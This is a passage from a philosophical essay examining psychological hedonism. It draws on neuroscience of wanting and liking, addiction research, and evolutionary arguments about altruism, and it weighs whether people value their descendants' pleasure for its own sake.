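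These results show that enjoying something is not enough to make an animal pursue it. A hedonist can accept that, because dopamine might be what turns an expectation of pleasure into effort. A rat without dopamine would then be like a man too exhausted to walk to a restaurant he loves. An animal that pursues something without expecting to enjoy it would be a greater problem for hedonism.

### The salt experiment

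Berridge and another psychologist, Mike Robinson, looked for such a case in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained twelve rats with a solution about three times as salty as seawater. Rats usually won't drink anything that salty, so the experimenters infused it into their mouths through a tube. Just before each dose, a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A lever on the opposite wall came out before doses of sugar water, and a third lever was paired with neither. The rats did not have to press any of the levers.

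After at least fifty of these pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. The researchers then injected them with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again, but without delivering salt or sugar.

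The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one, so the injections had not just made them restless. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

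Many theories of learning hold that a cue attracts an animal only because something good has followed it in the past. Nothing good had ever followed this lever. Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which in simplified form is

pull of the cue now = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the value the animal has learned to attach to the cue, κ (kappa) reflects the current state of its brain and body, and γV is the value of what it expects later, discounted for delay. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so κ does not change the learned value. If r is −2, V is zero, and salt deficiency raises log κ to 5, the lever's pull rises from −2 to +3 without any new learning.

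The experiment shows that wanting something doesn't require remembering it as pleasant. It is less clear that wanting something doesn't require *expecting* it to be pleasant, because the rats would have enjoyed the salt. When the experimenters gave them the solution later that day, they made forty times as many pleasure reactions to it as they ever had before. Over 80 per cent had also made such reactions to the lever before tasting anything. A hedonist can say that the rats' new bodily state led them to expect a pleasant taste, which they then pursued. Robinson and Berridge think that the rats' brains combined a memory of the salty sensation with their present need. Whether that amounts to expecting pleasure depends on how much foresight an expectation requires.

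Robinson and Berridge also cite earlier experiments in which rats had to choose an action to get salt. Rats newly short of salt often failed to do this until they had tasted it again and found it good. Their choices seem to have depended on the pleasure they had learned to expect, even though a cue for salt could attract them before they had learned to expect that pleasure.

The result may not carry over to people. According to *Salt need needs investigation*, the change from disliking salt to liking it when the body needs it is "vestigial at best in humans", and no reliable study has found salt-deficient people spontaneously wanting salt. The experiment shows how wanting can work in a mammal's brain, but any evidence that people want things they do not expect to enjoy has to come from elsewhere.

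### Addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge challenge the traditional view that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue in order to escape the misery of withdrawal, two motives that fit hedonism. They point out that people become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal, and to nicotine, which is not very pleasurable. Many also relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended.

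The two proposed a different explanation in 1993, the incentive-sensitization theory. In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive to drugs and to cues for them, and this change can last for years. Because dopamine produces wanting rather than liking, the sight of a syringe or a familiar street can set off stronger and stronger urges while the drug gives no more pleasure than before, or even less.

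Their theory is about people who feel intense urges to take a drug even though they sincerely want to quit, and who may no longer expect to enjoy it much, not about everyone who takes drugs. They cite an estimate that only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and they accept that many people take drugs for enjoyment, for company or to relieve distress.

In one experiment they describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button gave them salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling they could report or any detectable effect on the heart. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. This looks like wanting without pleasure, but it is doubtful that the users wanted cocaine as an end in the sense that matters to the hedonist,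 because they did not think they were choosing it. A hedonist could also suggest that the drug gave them pleasure they were unaware of.

An addict who spends the afternoon raising money and finding a dealer is a better example, because he is plainly planning how to achieve an aim. He may also have to solve new problems every day, which makes his addiction hard to explain as mere habit. The hedonist's best reply is that the addict wants relief from the craving, and this must be true of many addicts. Robinson and Berridge answer that people also relapse when they are not in distress, and sometimes without strong craving.

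The theory is still disputed, especially for heroin and other opioids, since most of the original evidence came from stimulants such as cocaine. Critics cite brain scans of people addicted to heroin in which 50 milligrams of the drug produced a euphoric high but no detectable release of dopamine. In their latest review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply that these people were on methadone and had taken their last dose only a day earlier, so tolerance may have hidden the effect. Two other studies found dopamine release after opioids in people who were not dependent on them. In one, morphine changed the scan signal by only 8 or 9 per cent, but Robinson and Berridge argue that such a change may reflect a nearly fivefold rise in dopamine. They admit that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

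This dispute matters less for hedonism than for the theory of addiction. If heroin can produce euphoria without releasing dopamine, as the critics claim, that is one more reason to think dopamine does not cause pleasure.

### What the hedonist loses

One hedonist premise is that the strength of a desire rises and falls with the pleasure a person expects from satisfying it. Research on addiction gives good reason to think this is false of some people, whose urges grow while the pleasure they expect stays the same or declines. The research also counts against Bentham's strict version of hedonism, but that version was already hard to believe of addicts.

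Hedonists can narrow their claim to choices that people make by considering their options and endorse on reflection. An addict who sincerely wants to quit has conflicting motives, and the urge he gives in to may not show what he values. The experiments on wanting and liking do not show that such a person has an end besides pleasure when he reflects, and they are not evidence against hedonism about value.

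This retreat weakens psychological hedonism, which was meant to cover everything people want, because some addicts do seem to pursue a drug for no further end. But such a case would give little support to pluralists who think that people want knowledge or justice for its own sake. For that dispute, it is more useful to ask how people decide when they are not acting on an overpowering urge.

### Pleasure as a common currency

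Choosing between unlike things requires some way to compare them. *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), the philosopher's short account of his book, gives the example of someone deciding whether honey is worth getting stung for. If the brain represents the pain of the stings and the pleasure of the honey on one scale, it can subtract one from the other.

The physiologist Michel Cabanac made the general proposal in *Pleasure: The Common Currency* (1992). He had already studied alliesthesia, in which the same stimulus becomes pleasant or unpleasant depending on what the body needs. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) gives the everyday examples that food is more pleasant when we are hungry and warmth is more pleasant when we are cold. Pleasure therefore seems well suited to ranking competing needs.

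In one of Cabanac's experiments, lightly dressed volunteers walked on a treadmill in a climate chamber. In some sessions they rated how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the effort were. In others they could adjust the temperature or the slope, and they tended to choose combinations with a high total rating. Cabanac concluded that people trade one need against another by maximising their total pleasure minus displeasure.

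This is better evidence for hedonism than the old observation that people feel pleased when they get what they want, because the ratings help to predict what people will choose. But warmth and effort are the cases that favour hedonism most, since almost everyone who wants to be less tired on a treadmill wants it for the sake of comfort. It would take more evidence to show that people decide the same way about telling a painful truth or looking after a sick friend.

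Carruthers thinks that they do. In *Valence and Value* (2018), he argues that valence (pleasantness or unpleasantness) is probably one and the same thing in pains, emotions, moods and desires, and that it seems to play a fundamental role in motivating every kind of intentional action. If so, a hedonist has an argument that does not depend on finding a selfish motive behind each good deed:

1. People choose between options by comparing how pleasant or unpleasant they are.
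2. Whatever settles the comparison is what people ultimately want.
3. So people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of displeasure.

Carruthers sets out this new form of hedonism in order to refute it. He accepts the first premise, properly understood, and rejects the second.

The second premise is also doubtful, because a common scale makes it possible to trade things off but does not show how many things a person wants for their own sake. A shopper may compare a coat, a bicycle and a concert ticket by their prices in pounds, but she does not want them for the sake of pounds. In the decision model from the first section, the brother gives every outcome a single score, yet his sister's survival and the survival of the Earth can both be terminal values.

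The hedonist will answer that pleasure differs from a price or a utility score because it feels good and people plainly want it. Carruthers therefore needs to explain what role pleasure plays when people choose.

### Carruthers's account of choice

Suppose a man is deciding whether to drive through the night to see a friend in hospital. He finds it unpleasant to imagine the drive but pleasant to imagine his friend's relief when he walks in. The pleasure outweighs the displeasure, so he goes.

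In *Pleasure and Desire*, a 2025 article about his next book, Carruthers says that when a person imagines doing something, the brain's systems for evaluating things respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, as they would to a real one. This feeling becomes part of how the person represents the outcome, and makes it attractive or repulsive. Carruthers thinks desiring something consists in representing it this way. Comparing the options then leads to an intention to act.

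In this account, people have the relevant feelings when they make the choice. The man need not believe that he will feel good at the hospital, as the publisher's description of *Human Motives*, printed by Akademika, makes explicit. This removes the difficulty of explaining why people die for others. A mother who expects to die can still find the thought of her son alive pleasant now, and the thought of him dead unbearable.

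An older kind of hedonist also gave this explanation. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Timothy Schroeder's book on desire, the philosopher Moritz Schlick explained action by the pleasure a person takes now in a future prospect, which may be selfish or unselfish. Like the charitable reading of Mill, this view allows people to want anything whose prospect pleases them.

Carruthers thinks hedonism would follow if the felt-quality theory of pleasure were right, because the pleasure itself would be what makes an option attractive. He argues instead that pleasure represents its object as good, roughly as vision represents a strawberry as red. The pleasure of tasting the strawberry presents it as good to some degree, and so makes it seem worth eating more, without requiring any thought that contains the word "good".

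If this is right, the pleasant thought of the friend's relief presents that relief as good, rather than the man's own later feelings. He is moved by his friend's relief and may want it for its own sake. Carruthers concludes that altruism is possible and common, even though feelings decide every such choice. The evidence that seemed to support hedonism now fits pluralism about motives.

He also rejects the popular view that a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or to continue. People enjoy finishing a tedious job, but they rarely want the finishing to go on or to take on another one. He thinks desires contain pleasure, not the other way around.

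Carruthers is probably right about altruism, but his argument may need less theory than he uses. Suppose pleasure is only an attractive quality and represents nothing. The man already has the pleasant thought while sitting at home, so if that pleasure were all he wanted, he could stay there and go on imagining the visit. He drives to the hospital because he wants his friend to have company or because he wants some later pleasure of his own, and we still have to find out which. The present feeling may cause his choice without being its aim, just as Feinberg's liner burns coal to cross the ocean but doesn't make the voyage in order to burn coal.

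The same point limits what Carruthers has shown. His account allows that people can want a friend's relief for its own sake, but it also allows for people who think only of themselves. A man deciding whether to visit a sick friend might imagine his own satisfaction at the bedside and find that prospect pleasant. To learn whether he was moved by that prospect or by the prospect of his friend's relief, one would have to change one of them and see whether he still goes.

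### Can pleasure be mistaken?

If pleasure represents things as good, it should be able to represent them wrongly, so Carruthers has to say what this goodness is. He argues that pleasure and displeasure carry information about adaptive value, which he understands as inclusive fitness. This is roughly how much something helps an organism pass on its genes, including through relatives who share them.

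Carruthers does not think that people represent adaptive value *as* adaptive value, so this need not bring back selfishness or a bias towards descendants. A man who enjoys a strawberry is not thinking about his genes. In *For a science of layered mechanisms*, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2014) likewise distinguishes a behaviour's function from the person's goal. People ate out of hunger, pleasure or habit long before anyone knew about proteins and vitamins, and they do not usually court and have sex in order to reproduce.

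Carruthers's account also implies, more strangely, that some of our kindest feelings may be mistakes. If a childless woman enjoys the thought of rescuing a stranger at great risk to herself, her pleasure seems to present the rescue as good, though it is bad for her inclusive fitness. Carruthers can still call her an altruist, because the stranger's survival is what strikes her as good. But most people would not think her feeling is mistaken, so it is odd to measure its accuracy by fitness. One could avoid this problem by dropping the evolutionary standard and keeping the rest of his account.

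Addiction raises a different problem for Carruthers, because the addict seems to choose a drug without finding the prospect of it good in any way. He discussed this in *Human Motives* and in a draft called *Liking versus Wanting*, which he abandoned after a reviewer noticed how much it overlapped with an earlier paper by Richard Holton and Berridge. His more everyday example is a writer who plays solitaire to take a break, decides to stop after one more game, and then finds himself starting another. The writer is bored, expects no enjoyment from winning and has nothing against going back to work.

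The draft's solution is that people can acquire goals in two ways. They can imagine their options and respond to them with feeling, or the brain's reward systems can set a goal directly, without any pleasant thought. In the second case, the addict then reasons about how to get the drug and becomes upset if he fails, as people do when any goal is frustrated. This is plausible, but it means anticipated feeling does not drive every choice. The first premise of the common-currency argument for hedonism then fails as a universal claim, and the argument can cover only reflective choices.

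Scientists and philosophers disagree about how feeling produces action. Schroeder argues that pleasure comes after the dopamine signal and affects action no more directly than any of the senses does. His reviewer replies that Schroeder has not shown that pleasure is located in the single brain region he assigns it to, and that pleasure and action may influence each other through loops in the brain. If Schroeder is right, Carruthers is mistaken about how people choose, and hedonism faces an even more serious problem.

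### Pleasure as a teacher

Castelfranchi doubts that pleasure is normally a goal. He compares the mind to a heating system that switches on and off to maintain the temperature set on its thermostat. The designer also built the system to save fuel, but it does not measure its fuel use or act to reduce it. Maintaining the temperature is a real goal of the system, but Castelfranchi calls saving fuel a pseudo-goal because the system only works as if it were pursuing it.

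Castelfranchi thinks that people usually pursue esteem, sex, power and love rather than the pleasure of achieving them. When they do achieve one of these goals, the pleasure helps them learn by marking that state as worth pursuing again and helping the mind rank it against others. He accepts that a person *can* aim at pleasure, as a true hedonist does, but thinks this is only one goal among many.

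Castelfranchi gives two main reasons for doubting the hedonist view that people pursue their goals for pleasure. People achieve many goals without feeling any pleasure, especially when they are doing a duty. And engineers can build machines that pursue goals, succeed and fail without feeling anything, so pursuing a goal does not require pleasure. Neither reason is decisive, because a person may have expected pleasure and been disappointed, and people might need pleasure even if machines do not. But Castelfranchi also offers a non-hedonist explanation of why pleasure is so closely connected with what people want. The two would be connected if pleasure taught people what to want, even if they rarely wanted the pleasure itself.

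In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016), the philosopher Justin Garson develops this alternative into a second kind of hedonism, which he calls reinforcement hedonism. On this view, a person can ultimately desire anything, but only association with pleasure and pain strengthens or weakens those desires. He calls the familiar claim about ultimate desires inferential hedonism.

A boy might begin to help his younger sister because he enjoys his parents' praise, and over the years come to want to help her for her own sake. Inferential hedonism would then be false of him, although reinforcement hedonism might still be true. Garson recommends accepting reinforcement hedonism and rejecting inferential hedonism, as a compromise between people who believe in altruism and people who suspect that pleasure ultimately explains everything we do. The compromise also keeps the correct part of the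 old argument from learning.

Reinforcement hedonism is not obviously true either. The salt-deprived rats had never enjoyed strong salt, so past pleasure had not strengthened their attraction to the lever. Garson could reply that his claim concerns a person's lasting ultimate desires, not sudden attraction to a cue. He draws support from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose work on salt-hungry rats, like other research, suggests that they must taste the salt again before they will act to get it.

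Reinforcement hedonism puts no limit on the list of terminal values, which matters for the extended hedonic proposal. A father may have come to love his daughter partly through the pleasure of holding her as a baby, and may now want her to flourish for her own sake. But he could have come to love music or his home town in the same way.

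## Adding the pleasure and pain of one's descendants

The extended hedonic proposal adds the pleasure and pain of a person's descendants to the psychological hedonist's list of terminal values. But parents who say they want their children to be happy may want different things, and in some cases the new item adds nothing.

### What parents might want

The extended proposal reduces to psychological hedonism if people want their descendants to be happy only for the sake of their own peace of mind. For example, a mother whose daughter has moved abroad may want only to stop worrying. Believing that her daughter is happy gives her peace of mind, and she wants her daughter to be happy because that is the surest way to come to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two similar explanations hedonists give for why a father gives his child a good start in life. He may enjoy having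 the intention, or he may expect that having it will somehow bring him pleasure later.

On the direct reading, the mother wants her daughter to be happy even if she herself never hears about it. This is the only reading of the proposal that conflicts with psychological hedonism.

Passing on genes may explain how parents came to have their desires, but it does not describe what they desire. People who say that parents care for their children in order to pass on their genes confuse two kinds of altruism, which the philosopher Stich (2006) separates in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*. Behaviour is evolutionarily altruistic if it lowers an organism's own inclusive fitness and raises another's, and psychologically altruistic if it comes from an ultimate desire for another's well-being. A plant can be evolutionarily altruistic although it has no desires. A mother who nurses her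 baby for the baby's sake is usually altruistic only in the psychological sense, because the baby carries copies of her genes.

The genetic explanation therefore fits both readings, because natural selection could have produced parents who want their children to be well or parents who merely feel awful when their children are not.

### The dying mother

In the decision model, the direct reading gives a parent this utility:

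U = own balance + w × (the sum of her children's balances)

A person's balance is their pleasure minus their pain. The weight w is how much a parent values a unit of a child's pleasure compared with a unit of her own. If w is 0, she is a psychological hedonist. If w is 1, she cares about each child as much as about herself. On the peace-of-mind reading, w is always 0, and what happens to her children affects her utility only by changing how she feels.

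Both readings usually predict the same choices, since parents tend to find out how their children are doing. They predict different choices when a parent's belief is false. Suppose a dying mother will never see her son again. She must choose between two futures, and will forget the choice as soon as she has made it. In one, her son suffers but she believes he is thriving. In the other, he thrives but she believes he is suffering. Her last days will be worth +10 to her if she believes he is thriving and −10 if she believes he is suffering. His life will be worth +50 to him if he thrives and −50 if he suffers.

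If she wants only peace of mind, she chooses the future in which her son suffers, because it scores +10 and the one in which he thrives scores −10. If she also wants his happiness for its own sake, with a weight w of 1/2, the future in which he suffers scores 10 + ½(−50) = −15 and the one in which he thrives scores −10 + ½(50) = +15. She then chooses the future in which he thrives, even though she will die miserable and mistaken about how he is doing.

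She will choose her son's happiness whenever w is above 1/5, the weight at which the two futures score the same. One could estimate w by making her last days worse and seeing when she changes her mind.

A hedonist can reply that the mother would feel horror while choosing the future in which her son suffers, even if she forgot it a moment later. On Bentham's version of hedonism, that moment would have to contain more than 20 units of pain to change her choice. Mill's version could require less, as it could for the soldier. The reply is less convincing if she chooses calmly, as many parents do when they buy life insurance.

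### Grandchildren and later generations

The formula covers children only, while the proposal covers all descendants. In *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth* (1989), the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker extend parental concern to later generations by nesting it. In their model, a parent's utility depends on her own consumption and on the utility of each of her children, which in turn depends on the utility of each of *their* children, and so on. With balances of pleasure and pain in place of consumption, and a fixed weight for each child, the formula becomes

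V(parent) = own balance + w × (the sum of V for each child)

A grandchild now has weight w × w, and a great-grandchild w × w × w. Suppose everyone has two children, every life has the same balance, and w is 0.4. The two children together count for 0.8 of the parent's own life, the four grandchildren for 0.64, and the eight great-grandchildren for 0.512. If the family continues for ever, the total is

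1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Her own life makes up 20 per cent of everything she cares about, her children 16 per cent, and her grandchildren and later descendants the remaining 64 per cent. These weights alone do not tell us how a parent will spend her time or money, because people can do much more for their children than for descendants two centuries away. That may be why most people show far less concern for posterity than the weights seem to imply.

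When the weight w is 0.5, each generation counts for as much as the parent herself, and the series becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + … , which has no finite total. Totals therefore cannot rank two futures in which the family flourishes forever, even if one contains an extra century of misery. Adding up only the differences between such futures still allows a comparison, but the results are extreme. With w at 0.4, a mother would give up at most 4 units of her own pleasure to bring every descendant one extra unit, whereas with w at 0.5 she would accept any finite amount of pain.

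In Barro and Becker's model, the weight a parent gives to each child falls as the number of children rises. The model also requires the weight on successive generations to shrink quickly enough to keep the total finite. Economists have good mathematical reasons for this condition, but it is not evidence about how much people love their great-grandchildren.

Nesting also leaves grandparents without any concern of their own for their grandchildren. If a man does not care about his children, they do not appear in his V, so they do not appear in his mother's either. Yet when parents neglect their children, a grandmother often takes them in. Another problem is that V includes whatever the child wants. If a daughter wants people to read her novels after her death, her mother's utility includes whether people read them, which is neither pleasure nor pain. A defender of the extended proposal should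 therefore give each descendant's balance its own weight, which does not depend on the wishes of the generation in between.

### Genes and weights

Biology may seem to supply those weights. *Going That Extra Mile*, a study of how far people travel to see their relatives, sets out the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964. Natural selection favours a helpful behaviour when

r × B > C

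C is how much reproductive fitness the helper loses, B is how much the recipient gains, and r is the probability that the two share a gene by descent. r is 1/2 for a parent and child or for full siblings, 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene that makes people give up one offspring to save three of a sibling's can spread, because half of three is more than one.

The rule resembles the utility formula with r in place of w, but it measures costs and benefits in offspring, not pleasure. Using r as the weight anyway would give children a weight of 1/2 and grandchildren 1/4. With these nested weights, an endless family with two children per parent has no finite total.

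Hamilton's rule weights benefits to relatives by how closely they are related, whether or not they are descendants. A man is as closely related to his sister as to his daughter, and to his niece as to his granddaughter. Parents may still help their children more, because children need more help and have their reproductive years ahead of them. But if the genetic explanation is the reason for adding descendants to the list, it is also a reason for adding siblings, nieces and cousins.

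### Would pleasure alone make reliable parents?

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson use evolution to argue for the direct reading. Human children need a lot of care for many years, and parents who don't provide it may have no grandchildren. Natural selection has therefore almost certainly shaped the desires that make parents provide it. Sober and Wilson compare three possibilities. Parents might want their children to do well as an end in itself. They might want only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feel good when their children do well and bad when they don't. Or they might have both kinds of motive.

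Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that altruistic parents would have been less likely than purely hedonistic ones to arise in ancestral populations, or that their minds would have used more energy. They think the important difference is that purely hedonistic parents would provide care less reliably, and they give four arguments for this.

Stich examines these arguments by describing two kinds of hedonistic parent. One believes she will feel bad later if she does not help her child. The other already feels bad because her child needs help, and believes that helping will make the feeling stop. In both cases, the desire to help is instrumental and depends on a belief about the parent's own feelings.

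Sober and Wilson first argue that the link between belief and feeling will sometimes fail. A tired father might see that his child is in trouble and feel very little, but he would still have a reason to act if he were altruistic. They also argue that the feelings must be strong enough for the pleasure of seeing one's children do well to exceed the pleasures of chocolate ice cream and a head massage. They think this would take some tricky engineering.

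Stich replies that fear faces the same difficulties. A person who sees a tiger on the path has to fear the tiger far more than stubbing a toe while running away. Natural selection could have done without fear and given people an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. But people do feel fear, so awkward mechanisms that work through emotion evidently can evolve. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that altruistic parents would need some fine-tuning too, because their desire to help their children has to override all their other ultimate desires.

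The comparison with fear answers Sober and Wilson's worry that an emotional link would be too unreliable to evolve, because it shows that an emotion can help to produce useful behaviour. But fear may not be an example of a hedonistic motive, since a frightened man may run to get away from the tiger rather than to get rid of his fear.

Sober and Wilson's third argument is that two motives are safer than one. If concern for the child and concern for one's own feelings each produced care nine times in ten, and failed independently, at least one would produce care 99 times in 100. Stich accepts the principle but points out that backups also have disadvantages. People have only one heart and one liver, although a spare would sometimes save their lives. Sober and Wilson have not shown that the benefits of a second parental motive would outweigh its disadvantages.

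Stich finds the fourth argument much stronger. Suppose a mother cares for her baby only because she expects it to make her feel better, and it doesn't. If she can learn from experience, her desire to care for the baby should weaken, as instrumental desires do when they stop producing the expected result. Stich notes that she might instead conclude that she had picked the wrong way to help. But her belief that helping relieves her distress is still an ordinary belief, which bad luck or a mistaken theory could overturn. After a month of trying to soothe a screaming infant, for example, she might notice that earplugs bring more relief. If she lost the belief altogether, she would look after the baby only by accident. An ultimate desire for the baby's welfare does not depend on this belief.

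Stich answers that the mother's assumption may not be an ordinary belief. Psychologists and philosophers have described what he calls sub-doxastic states, which contribute to reasoning as beliefs do but which a person usually cannot notice or revise. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, speakers rely on grammatical rules of this kind, and someone with completely mistaken opinions about grammar still speaks normally. If "I will feel bad unless I help my child" were such a state, evidence would not dislodge it, and a hedonistic parent would be as reliable as an altruistic one. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson's argument has not ruled out this possibility.

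The philosopher Armin Schulz defends Sober and Wilson in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011). He thinks that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion, and that the others are too weak to support everything Stich concludes from them. The second complaint has some merit, because Sober and Wilson argue only that purely selfish motives are *unlikely* to have evolved, and showing that an unrevisable assumption is possible doesn't show that it is likely. But our ancestors presumably avoided pain long before they had desires about anyone's welfare, and it might have been easier for natural selection to attach new feelings to the old motive than to create a new motive. Nobody knows how probable either change was.

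Stich's unrevisable assumption also makes it hard to say what "instrumental" means. Earlier sections treated a parent's desire as instrumental if it would disappear along with the benefit she expects from it. The mother Stich describes would go on wanting to help her child however often she discovered that helping did her no good, but Stich still counts her desire as instrumental because a hidden assumption connects it with her own pleasure. Her behaviour and anything she could report about herself would barely distinguish her from a mother who loved her child for its own sake.

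According to a review of *The Moral Psychology Handbook* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a later chapter by Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder concludes that evolutionary arguments have done little to advance the debate. The reviewer is more critical of egoism than they are. He asks why anyone should believe it, since people appear to have many different motives and neither evolutionary theory nor the science of the mind offers serious evidence otherwise. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it does not establish that parents are altruistic.

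### Whether children make parents happy

Sober and Wilson's fourth argument would matter more if looking after children often felt worse than parents expected. In 2004, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues published a study in which 909 working women in Texas divided the previous day into episodes and rated how they had felt during each one. Looking after their children ranked below cooking, shopping and watching television for pleasant feelings, but above housework, paid work and commuting.

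Other studies have found more favorable results for parents. *In Defense of Parenthood* (2013), by Katherine Nelson and her colleagues, found that parents, especially fathers, reported more happiness and meaning than people without children, and more positive emotion while caring for their children than during their other activities. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found in 2014 that Americans who lived with children had both more joy and more stress in their daily lives. Because people who become parents differ from those who don't in income, age and marriage, none of these comparisons clearly shows how having a child affects a person's happiness.

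Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about motives. A mother who enjoys television more than feeding her son still feeds him, but this does not refute the hedonist, because her alternative is to watch television while he cries, which she might enjoy even less than feeding him. The ratings are more relevant to the decision to have a child. If parenthood turned out to lower people's happiness, they may still have chosen it because they wrongly expected pleasure, like the man who steps into the scalding shower. That explanation works less well for a couple who found their first child exhausting, expect a second to be the same, and want one anyway.

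### Enduring pain for relatives

People can answer questionnaires about helping without making any sacrifice, so Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, tested how much pain people would actually bear for others. Participants did an exercise that skiers use in training, sitting against a wall as though on a chair, with thighs and calves at right angles. The position becomes steadily more painful, and the pain rises sharply after about 100 seconds.

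In the first experiment, 24 students at Oxford did the exercise on successive days, earning 40 pence for every 20 seconds they held the position. Before each attempt, the experimenters told the student whether the money would go to the student, a parent or sibling, a more distant relative such as an aunt or grandparent, or a cousin. The experimenters sent relatives their cheques directly, and students did not learn their times until they had stood up or sat down on the floor.

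Students held the position longest for themselves, then for parents and siblings, then for aunts, uncles and grandparents. They held it no longer for this last group than for cousins, though the group's relatedness, Hamilton's r, is twice that of cousins. Madsen and colleagues ran further experiments, some with Zulu participants in South Africa. People in both cultures tended to endure more pain for closer relatives, but the times did not rise in exact proportion to relatedness.

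These results are evidence that people will endure pain to benefit relatives, but they do not show why. The experimenters enclosed a note with each cheque explaining where the money came from, so a student might have looked forward to a grateful telephone call from his sister. Another might have held on because she would have felt guilty about giving her mother only 40 pence. Madsen and colleagues argue that they ruled out reciprocity, the hope of getting help in return, but a participant who expects no help may still expect to feel pleased or ashamed.

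On the direct reading, the results are awkward for the extended proposal because none of the recipients in the Oxford experiment was a participant's child. If people value only their own welfare and that of their descendants for its own sake, then participants who endured pain for siblings or cousins must have done so for their own peace of mind. But if that explains enduring pain for a sister, it is hard to see why enduring pain for a daughter should need a different explanation.

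Medical Xpress (2011) reports an experiment at the University of Bath in which people did a similar exercise for a penny a second, once for themselves and once for each of four colleagues. They held out much longer for close friends than for acquaintances, and often about one and a half times as long for their closest friends as for themselves. This could mean that they cared more about their friends' money than their own. They may also have thought it undignified to suffer for a few pennies of their own, or worried that a friend would hear how soon they had given up.

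It is also unclear whether people care about relatedness itself. According to *Going That Extra Mile*, researchers disagree about how far knowledge of genetic relatedness directly drives help to relatives, and how far other features of the relationship do. Emotional closeness may be one such feature, but it does not follow relatedness exactly. Khan, Brewer and Archer (2020), in *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression*, expected people to feel closer to full siblings than to half siblings, who are half as closely related. They found no such difference among 240 participants, who reported more conflict with their full siblings. In a second study, 214 people also reported more physical aggression with full siblings. Full siblings may have had more chances to fight if they spent more of their childhood living together. Still, setting w equal to r does not describe how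 these people felt about their siblings.

### Gifts of money

Economists have tested parental concern by looking at what parents give their grown-up children. Suppose a mother cares about her own standard of living and, with a lower weight, about her son's. She earns £90,000 and he earns £30,000. Of their combined £120,000, she would most like to keep £80,000 and see him have £40,000, so she gives him £10,000. If she earned £10,000 more and he earned £10,000 less, their combined income would be the same and she would want the same division, so she would give him £20,000. In general, a pound moved from the child's income to the parent's should increase the gift by exactly a pound.

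Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff tested this prediction in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (1997), using data from a long-running survey of American families and the households their children set up. Among parents who were already giving money to a child, moving a dollar of income from the child to the parents increased the gift by less than 13 cents. In the example, the mother's gift would have risen from £10,000 to less than £11,300, and her son would have been almost £9,000 poorer.

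This is strong evidence against the simple economic model of the altruistic parent. The three economists derived the same one-for-one prediction from a version with uncertain incomes and limits on borrowing, so these complications do not easily explain the evidence.

The result casts doubt on the model's assumption that parents look only at how much each person ends up with. Although it is often described as evidence against parental altruism, it does not favour the peace-of-mind reading over the direct one, because the model makes the same assumption under both. A mother who wanted only the comfort of thinking her son well off would also divide the family's money in the way that pleased her most, and would make up his lost income pound for pound if she knew about it.

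Parents might also care about other things. They might enjoy giving presents of a certain size, or give money in return for visits. They might worry that a son who never felt the loss of a job would not look for another. The extended proposal can account for this worry if they think he will be happier in the long run for having managed alone. But some parents want their children to be independent even if it does not make them happier, so they want something other than their children's pleasure. Sober and Wilson likewise suppose that parents want their children to live and be healthy, which is not quite the same as wanting them to enjoy themselves.

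### Adopted children

Adoptive parents are usually not genetically related to the children they raise. In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared the time, money and attention that different kinds of American families gave to children in their first year of school. Couples who had adopted gave more than any other group, partly because they tended to be richer and better educated. After allowing for these differences, they still gave about as much as couples raising their biological children.

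Adoptive parents' concern for their children is compatible with the genetic explanation. Parents cannot perceive genes, so natural selection could only have made them respond to signs of kinship, such as having cared for a child since infancy. For most of human history, children who showed those signs were usually real kin. Adoptive parents respond to the same signs. There may also be a cultural explanation. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, suggests that a desire for the welfare of one's own children may be "hardwired", while people may acquire other ultimate desires to help from the norms of their community. For example, a couple who adopt because their church expects it could come to want the child's welfare for its own sake.

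The extended proposal depends on what "descendants" means. If it means genetic descendants, the proposal implies that adoptive parents care about their children only for the sake of their own feelings, though adoptive parents seem to treat their children much as other parents do. It is more reasonable to include adopted children, but then the criterion is a relationship of care rather than descent, and people also have such relationships with younger brothers, pupils and elderly parents. Leaving all of them off the list would need further justification.

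### People without children, and a world without births

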